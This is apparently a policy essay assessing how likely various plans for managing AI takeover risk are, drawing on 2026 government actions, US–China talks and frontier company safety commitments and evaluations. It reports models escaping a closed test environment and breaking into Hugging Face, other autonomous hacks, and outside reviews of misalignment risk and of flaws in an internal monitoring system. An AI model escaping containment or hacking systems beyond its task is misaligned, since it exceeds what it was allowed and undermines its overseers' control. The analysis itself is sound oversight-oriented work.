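The June order came about eight weeks after Mythos was announced, which is fast for a government that had opposed almost any duty on developers. The institutions the order created, such as the NSA's hacking test, also seem fairly durable. But Mythos threatened the government's own networks, so officials had a strong motive to act whether or not they believed in takeover risk. They would not necessarily have the same motive if a model were hiding its goals.

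The Fable letter, which came three days after the model's release, may instead reflect a grudge against Anthropic left over from the Pentagon dispute. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later count against this explanation, as does the FTC's subpoena to OpenAI, whose president and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump committee in 2025. Still, OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its own, so hostility may have affected how officials acted even if they would have acted anyway.

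About two months after the rogue agents of July, and five weeks before the midterms, the White House produced the accord. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% favoured slowing AI development. Trump could easily have wanted a signing ceremony for its electoral value alone, and in the same appearance he defended the rapid construction of data centres. The task force is slightly better evidence of lasting concern, because its 120 days run into February 2027, well after the election.

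In June, the government issued a binding order within days because foreigners could use a powerful model. After models broke into other people's computers without being asked, it took two months to arrange a promise, which came in September. A government worried mainly about losing control of AI would probably have responded faster and more forcefully to the break-ins than to foreign access.

The regulatory form of **Plan C** no longer depends entirely on Congress. A president who wanted to hold back a model in 2029 could try Lutnick's method and might get results the same evening, unless a law like the FRONTIER Act had blocked the use of the older powers by then. A government determined to let companies race would probably not have taken a leading model off the market, so the episode slightly favours Plan C over Plan D.

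But Plan C also requires political will to last for months. Even the full 30-day review is only half as long as the shortest lead in Greenblatt's version of the plan, and a company can keep doing research during the review. Political will can collapse quickly. In calls on 21 May, three businessmen got the president to drop a 90-day review within hours by mentioning China, and in 2029 they or their successors would have far more money at stake. Such calls might have less influence after an attack that had killed people.

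The year's measures match only half of Plan B. Officials took steps to protect the American lead by restricting foreign access and ordering better security for the models, but they have not asked any developer to use part of that lead for alignment research.

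## Relations between the United States and China, and the prospect of an agreement

Plan A requires an agreement with China, and Plan B requires a lead over China of at least a year. In early December 2026 the United States had neither. During the year the two governments agreed to hold talks about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people involved in major military decisions, but neither government promised to slow AI development. The American lead is probably about eight months, and Washington has been inconsistent about protecting it.

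### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met four times between October 2025 and November 2026, and they expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|
| Busan, October 2025 | None announced; a trade truce paused some export controls on both sides |
| Beijing, May 2026 | New trade and investment boards, which seem to leave out AI and advanced chips |
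| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | An understanding that people should be involved in major military decisions |

The Beijing summit produced little on AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the new boards "a management device" that left out the hardest questions. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and credited the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. The mood before the summit was poor. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

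September's agreement went further. The purpose of the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is nearly identical, so the two sides seem to agree on the terms. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

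The incident channel could matter for loss of control, but Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Governments can also report only the incidents they know about. No American frontier AI law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, so the US government might have had nothing to tell China about it.

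In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handled the AI talks before the September summit, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help with almost any later agreement, because a joint limit on dangerous capabilities would have little effect if the two sides measured those capabilities differently.

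The Shenzhen understanding is known mainly from Bessent's account. He told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that both presidents wanted a human involved before any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding extends a promise that Joe Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it requires little of either country, because generals rarely want to give a machine control of a war, "major" is undefined, and Bessent mentioned no inspections. It also does not limit the training of AI models.

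Trump was much blunter in public. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day he met Xi, he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). In September, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

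These promises are public commitments, the middle rung of the ladder. They make Plan A slightly more likely, because the two governments must be able to meet about AI before they can agree to inspect each other's data centres. But we would also expect a hotline between rivals who were racing each other, since the United States and the Soviet Union had one while they built missiles for a quarter of a century.

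### What China wants

Xi calls for control of AI more readily than Trump does. In November he said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In Washington two months earlier, he had used similar words and proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

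China's formal proposals are mostly about access to the technology. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan for AI governance in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan mentions safety but puts at least as much weight on helping poorer countries get computing power, data and training, and on giving the United Nations a central role. In Shenzhen, Xi offered $20 million for Asia-Pacific cooperation and new institutions in areas such as digital technology and data flows. None of these proposals would limit how capable a model can be.

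The Chinese government already reviews public chatbots before companies launch them. This is a stronger power than the US government has, although Chinese officials use it mainly to police political content. A national safety framework from September 2025 lists loss of control among the risks of AI, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Chinese officials therefore know the argument about loss of control, and they could use the existing reviews to stop a launch if they came to believe it.

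It's hard to tell how far Chinese leaders believe their own calls for human control of AI. China is behind the United States and would gain from persuading it to slow down, so we would expect Xi to make such calls whether he feared an AI takeover or only wanted time to catch up. Some Chinese policy also suggests that Beijing isn't thinking much about superintelligence. Its "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aims to put AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, and sets targets for adoption rather than for reaching AGI. A Chinese order to stop publishing the most capable open-weight models would suggest that the concern is sincere, because China leads in those models and would be giving up influence abroad.

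Experts from the two countries have gone further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series of meetings, brings together scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist. At their July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, they called for red lines that countries could verify and for developers to show that a model is safe before deploying it. The participants can't commit anyone to these measures, but if Friedman is right that a crisis favours whoever has a plan ready, a text signed by respected scientists from both countries could quickly become useful.

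### The American stance at summits and the United Nations

The Trump administration has consistently opposed international control of AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry, and the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration that China signed. At the UN Security Council that September, Kratsios rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally. He repeated this at the Delhi summit in February 2026, although the United States and China both endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration.

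The same month, the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel will only write reports, so the US vote against it suggests that the US government is a long way from accepting foreign inspectors.

This record is less damaging to Plan A than it looks, because the plan, as 80,000 Hours summarizes it, has no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and other countries can check that it does. A president who despises the United Nations could sign such an agreement with Xi and present it as a trade deal, and Trump plainly prefers bargaining with one strong leader to voting in a body of 193 countries. His remark in Shenzhen is a bigger obstacle than the UN votes, because he was objecting to any limits, no matter who sets them.

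### The size of the American lead

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the AI Futures Project's scenario, puts the American lead at "perhaps" eight months. Its author isn't sure whether the lead is growing or shrinking.

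An eight-month lead is too short for Plan B but long enough for the regulatory form of Plan C. Such estimates compare only released models, and the leading American companies have stronger ones in-house. If Chinese companies release their models sooner after training, the true gap is larger than the public one. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States also has far more computing power than China in 2029. Once AI systems do the research, a country with more chips can run more of these AI researchers, which could extend a lead of months into a decisive one.

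No American AI company can use the country's lead over China to slow down for safety on its own, because its nearest rival is usually another American company, often only weeks behind. The US government can use that lead for safety only by making all American developers slow down together, and so far it has not asked any of them to.

### Selling chips and policing them

China's main shortage is advanced chips, so chip exports are the most direct way for Washington to lengthen the lead. Its policy has changed direction repeatedly:

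- In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip the company had weakened to meet earlier export limits. In July it reversed the decision, and in August it took 15% of the revenue in return.
- In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, for a 25% share. On the same day the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, including H200s.
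- In November 2026 the H200 was still the best chip that China could buy with a licence. Bessent said there had been few orders, because China was trying to build its own chips, and guessed that it was "many years behind" in doing so.

China's drive for self-sufficiency has probably kept more Nvidia H200 chips out of the country this year than American policy has. That is convenient for Washington, but Beijing could decide at any time that it needs the chips more than self-sufficiency.

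Smuggling makes the lead harder to protect. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range mostly reflects how little is known. This uncertainty also matters for Plan A, because its proposed deal depends on finding nearly all existing chips. Plan A argues that a secret project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open projects.

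The best-documented recent case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that same month. Little happened in public until November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and Bessent said that Commerce had been late to act.

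Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that he understood both sides. This suggests that the administration was not determined to build a lead of one to three years, because a government that was would have accepted the quarrel.

The scandal led the administration to close a gap in its controls on remote access, through which Chinese firms can rent American chips abroad without importing them. In mid-November, as Trump left for Asia, it issued a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users. The rule also requires additional licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of the Commerce Department's export office, according to the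 Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An expert quoted by Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had never seen that happen before. Officials evidently wanted stricter controls and doubted that the responsible department would deliver them.

Many members of Congress want stricter export controls than the president does. The House has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review chip licences, requiring the Commerce Department to track chips after sale, and forcing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on Chinese chipmakers. But in December 2025 negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before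 Chinese ones.

Chip tracking is the most valuable of these ideas for safety because Plans A and B both need it. The others would lengthen the lead without determining how it is used. The administration's habit of trading chip access for calm relations is bad for Plan B but slightly favours Plan A, which requires chips to be negotiable. So far, though, Washington has used them to bargain for revenue and rare earths, not for safety.

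### The bargaining problem

China would negotiate in exchange for time to catch up and access to chips and the best models. Plan A offers most of this openly. One of its four principles is that other companies and countries should reach the frontier, and publishing American research methods would help them do so. An American official whose priority is keeping the lead would see those terms as surrender.

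Bessent seems to be such an official. In June he said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and in September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Terms he might like, such as a freeze that preserved America's current lead, would require Beijing to accept second place permanently and let American inspectors confirm it.

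*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds the same conflict in how the deal would be run. Under Plan A, each side could destroy the other's newer data centres if the agreement collapsed, but the scenario has no settled procedure for disputes over which research is too dangerous. In one episode, the two presidents shout and threaten until Xi gives way. The paper argues that the procedure is missing because any that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. With only two main parties, no neutral member could break a tie, and neither side would give a third country the casting vote.

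The critic also doubts that China would feel desperate enough to sign. China leads in many areas, including batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and electricity supply, and its leaders may not believe that an eight-month gap in one technology could ruin them. If a switch could wreck the rival's economy, whichever country depended less on AI might also be tempted to use it in an unrelated dispute.

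*Introducing Plan A*, by contrast, argues that Chinese leaders have the same reasons as American ones to fear social disruption and loss of control, and that an enforced tie would be an improvement for them because they are losing the race. It also argues that the deal requires no trust, because for about a decade neither side could hide enough chips from the other's auditors to win by cheating. One of the scenario's authors, replying to the critic for the AI Futures Project, conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but argued that the United States would then have more, since whichever side is falling behind wants the deal more.

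This reply is better than it first looks, but one side's interest in a deal may fade as the other's grows. Fear of the technology itself could interest both at the same time. Suppose Washington values winning the race at 1, an enforced tie at 0.7, and defeat by China or by machines at 0. If it thinks racing has an 80% chance of ending in victory, it should refuse even a deal that is certain to hold. If it comes to think the chance is only 50%, it should accept a deal that it thinks has more than about a 71% chance of holding (0.5 divided by 0.7).

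The numbers are invented, but they help show that whether a deal would hold is a separate question from whether an official would want one. People often confuse the two. Better verification makes Washington more confident that a deal will hold, but it doesn't persuade an official who still expects to win the race. Only evidence that winners may lose control of their own AI would do that, and there is little sign yet that the people negotiating with China believe this could happen.

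Kokotajlo's later proposal, to regulate American companies first and then invite China to match the rules, avoids part of the problem because the first step does not require China's agreement. The proposal relies on his premise that slowing the United States would slow China too. Kratsios's memo supports that premise, because if Chinese companies are copying American models on an industrial scale, they will have less to copy when American models improve more slowly.

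If the United States paused AI development, China could keep catching up until it reached the same level, so it might close an eight-month gap in roughly eight months even if it could go no further alone. US domestic rules could therefore achieve a Plan C delay without much risk, but a pause of several years would soon depend on whether China agreed to join. Washington would have to invite China early and be ready to show inspectors that it was following its own rules.

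### How fast an agreement could form: the test ban of 1963

The partial nuclear test ban is the most encouraging precedent for reaching an agreement quickly. The Cuban missile crisis ended on 28 October 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline the following June, and on 5 August 1963, just over nine months after the crisis, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. American and Soviet conduct in September 1962 would have been a very poor guide to what the two countries did in 1963, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen could be a similarly poor guide to 2029.

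The speed owed a lot to earlier work. Scientists from both blocs had met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect nuclear tests, and diplomats had been negotiating ever since. The equivalent work for AI would be developing devices that monitor data centres. A crisis in 2029 could lead to a treaty within months only if those devices were ready by then.

The comparison with the 1963 test ban treaty fails most clearly over inspections. That treaty needed no inspectors because each side could detect atmospheric explosions from outside the other's territory. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. Washington wanted about seven inspections a year, Moscow offered two or three, and the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. Both countries continued testing underground for decades. Training runs resemble underground tests, since the outside of a data centre reveals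 little about what the chips inside are computing. Most of Plan A concerns the kind of verification that Kennedy and Khrushchev couldn't agree on.

Kennedy and Khrushchev also agreed on what had nearly happened in 1962. Aerial photographs showed the missiles, and nobody disputed what a missile did. A misaligned model might leave only ambiguous test results, which experts in both countries would argue about. The critic similarly argues that nuclear deterrence worked partly because radar could detect a launch, whereas an AI takeover has no equally clear signal. An AI incident that killed many people would be less ambiguous, but officials might still blame hackers or each other.

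Finally, the test ban required little of either country, since both kept their arsenals and went on building more weapons. Plan A would hold back, for about a decade, what may be the most valuable technology either country has. In the United States, it would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. *Introducing Plan A* itself notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The START treaties on long-range missiles held for a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine weakened them, but they limited weapons that both governments hoped never to use.

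## What frontier AI companies have done when safety was costly

No government has yet made a developer slow down to work on misalignment, so any such delay has been the companies' own choice. How they acted when safety meant losing time, money or standing is therefore the best evidence for distinguishing between Plans C, D and E. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed some of its most important training after its models had hacked another company. Anthropic lost government business rather than drop two limits on the use of its models, but it had already withdrawn its promise to pause even if rivals did not. No company has yet given up months of a lead to do safety research.

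### What the companies promise

The five largest American developers have all published safety frameworks. The table shows to what extent each one promises to stop if a model becomes dangerous.

| Company and version | What it promises | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delay development and deployment | A model can automate AI research, and either Anthropic has a significant lead or all close competitors have strong safeguards | The chief executive and a safety officer |
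| OpenAI, April 2025 | Hold back release at the "High" threshold; have safeguards during development at "Critical" | Safeguards don't yet "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Company leadership, with oversight from a board committee |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Hold back release, and sometimes large-scale internal use; no clear promise to stop training | A model reaches a dangerous capability level and the safety case is inadequate | Internal review bodies |
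| Meta, February 2025 | Stop development | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, and Meta can't reduce the risk | Senior executives |
| xAI, August 2025 | No promise to pause development; may shut a system down temporarily | An imminent threat of serious harm | Staff responsible for the risk |

Meta's promise is the most absolute as written, but it covers weapons and hacking rather than loss of control. xAI did address loss of control, but it set a very low standard. Its model could pass a test of honesty under pressure as long as it lied in fewer than half the cases.

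In every case the company itself decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but leadership can reject its advice. OpenAI has also said it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. These documents are therefore better evidence of what a company wants others to expect of it than of what its executives would do with a rival close behind.

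### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained the strongest promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026.

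Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". Its main argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

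Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. First, the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the results arrived. Second, politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the requirements were impossible for any company to meet alone. The strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, was "currently not possible" according to a RAND study that Anthropic cites.

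An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains a conditional promise to delay. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every close competitor can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. But neither promise applies in the case that most people worry about, when a careless rival is close behind.

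A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In July Anthropic specified that steady progress wouldn't count, even if AI tools were making it much faster than it would otherwise be. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which is reasonable. But AIs could then be doing most of the research without triggering the promise, if something else, such as a chip shortage, kept overall progress steady.

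Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the policy change as a broken promise, and that many now expect the company to make only safety efforts that wouldn't interfere much with its business plans. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). One executive defended the change, saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence from inside the company, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar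 commitments.

The timing supports the critics' view. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said its latest model hadn't crossed an existing threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published the new policy and said openly that it wanted to restructure before reaching the higher levels. This is close to what a company on the way to Plan D would do, which is to loosen its commitments at about the time they began to constrain it.

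The change is still weaker evidence against Plan C than it looks, because Plan C only requires a company to use whatever lead it has for safety, and Anthropic's remaining promise is to do nearly that. But the promise depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, and a company under pressure to ship can easily believe that a rival is about to catch up.

The argument resumed on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI developed faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted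 more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Safety researchers and accelerationists presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead, so the statement is better evidence of distrust than of support for a pause.

### OpenAI slows down after the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. The models escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them complete the test. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed autonomous hacks, but the models involved already had internet access, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

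On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra, which had played no part in the hack. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as its framework required (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

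OpenAI announced a broader slowdown on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, although smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes securing the company's research environments, monitoring more of the reasoning that models write out as they work, and doing more alignment research. Chief executive Sam Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

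OpenAI's slowdown is the best precedent for Plan C so far. OpenAI gave up training time while Anthropic was a close competitor, and it slowed internal work as well as a release. It did this alone for a few weeks, although Anthropic had said in February that no developer could sensibly promise to do so.

But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its staff had been caught unaware, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), and a second escape could have brought lawsuits, new laws or worse. Two weeks is also far shorter than the two to nine months in Greenblatt's Plan C. The hold on the largest run lasted longer, but Epoch AI had listed a released version of Astra by 11 November, so Astra was delayed by at most about three months, and probably less. And OpenAI slowed down after an attack, whereas Plan C may require it to stop because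 of an ambiguous test result that nobody outside the company has heard about.

A company headed for Plan D could also have slowed down to protect itself. If a company headed for Plan C was twice as likely to slow down, the slowdown would raise the odds of Plan C over Plan D from 1:4 to 1:2. A likelihood ratio much higher than two would give too little weight to the bad publicity OpenAI was trying to contain.

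### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons cost Anthropic mainly money. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the supply-chain label before imposing it, so the company could have avoided it by giving in.

By 27 February, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic (Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). The count soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*). About half gave their names. The signatories accused the Pentagon of exploiting each company's fear that the others would give in.

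The episode shows that Anthropic's leaders will accept a serious loss for a principle even when they could avoid it, which is the top rung of the ladder. But the principle concerned how people use AI, and nobody asked the company to train its models more slowly. Rivals also took the business Anthropic gave up, which may have left its executives more convinced that a company that acts alone loses.

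### The employees' petition

On 28 July, soon after the Hugging Face hack, employees of the leading developers published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools, both technical and regulatory, for controlling how fast automated AI development proceeds. According to Willison, it had 1,324 signatures. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, its co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence.

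The signers want governments to have the means to slow AI down, but they aren't asking anyone to slow it yet, so the request is milder than some headlines suggested. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately describes this as a request for help building the tools, which Plan A would need most.

Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition and that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). He had also talked with the White House about building the tools so the government could use them later if it had to, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). On the day of the petition, however, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said publicly that the best safeguard is to give everyone access to very capable AI.

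The two companies went further in September. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access, and he committed Anthropic to doing so immediately.

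Executives rarely say such things about their own products, and these statements make Plan E look unlikely at both companies. They are weaker evidence for Plan C. The usual explanation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would prefer that all of them slow down but loses if it slows down alone. If so, a sincere company should push hard for rules that bind everyone, because such rules remove the disadvantage. The bill Anthropic circulated in October would let a model keep running until a judge stopped it, which is weaker than one would expect from such a company. The companies could also sign a pause agreement among themselves, though competition law might be an obstacle, and none has announced one.

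### Letting outsiders in

A company that works with outside evaluators has to show them some of its secrets, and their findings may hurt its reputation. The most important of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. xAI was not among the participants.

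On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

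METR's most quoted review came before the new access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report for August. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but asked for no redactions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

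In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", but it claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. Much of the reassurance therefore depends on the models' limited capabilities, which will grow as the companies keep training.

METR's staff saw much more evidence for their next assessment, but the public didn't. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found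 most informative, because it could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, and publishing the evidence might well have made the race worse. But the redactions also mean that outsiders must take METR's word on how far AI is already speeding up AI research, which is the most important question for every plan.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Unlike a bank examiner, METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic can ask it to leave.

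METR can still embarrass the companies, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that the arrangement is worthless. Anthropic let METR publish an unflattering review a month before the largest stock-market listing on record. METR also found several new vulnerabilities when it stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). A company that only wanted to look safe would probably have chosen a gentler evaluator. Under Plan C, embedded staff would also be the most likely to notice if a company was ignoring its own warnings.

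### Scorecards, staff and computing power

Independent scorecards give the companies poor marks. The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts grade developers on areas such as risk assessment and governance. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Anthropic and OpenAI each a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral received failing grades, with Mistral last. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a wider set of tests and worked with various outside testers.

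SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies manage risk, as a percentage. By mid-2026 Anthropic had the highest score, 35%. A company that matched the industry's best practice on every point would have scored 59%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying measures that a competitor already uses and can evidently afford. Their failure to do so suggests that they are willing to sacrifice little for safety, and it is harder to excuse than the failure to solve alignment.

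Both organisations want stricter rules, and the institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so their choice of criteria isn't neutral. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose customers can add their own safeguards (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). Scorecards also reward companies for publishing documents, which takes little effort. Neither score measures what a company would do if safety meant falling behind competitors.

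Figures on staff and computing power would be more useful, but no frontier developer regularly publishes comparable ones. Anthropic's policy requires only "the allocation of sufficient resources". In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team broke up in May 2024, and Fortune reported that it had never received anything close to that share.

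In Greenblatt's Plan D, perhaps ten people in each company are trying to put safety measures in place against misalignment. Anthropic and OpenAI employ many more safety researchers than that, but Greenblatt is counting only those who prepare for the worst case with little help from the rest of the company, and ten may not be far off for that group. Among American developers, Plan E looks most plausible for xAI, given its failing grade and thin framework, though the grade doesn't measure how many people inside the company are trying to put safety measures in place.

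### Whether any company has a lead to spend

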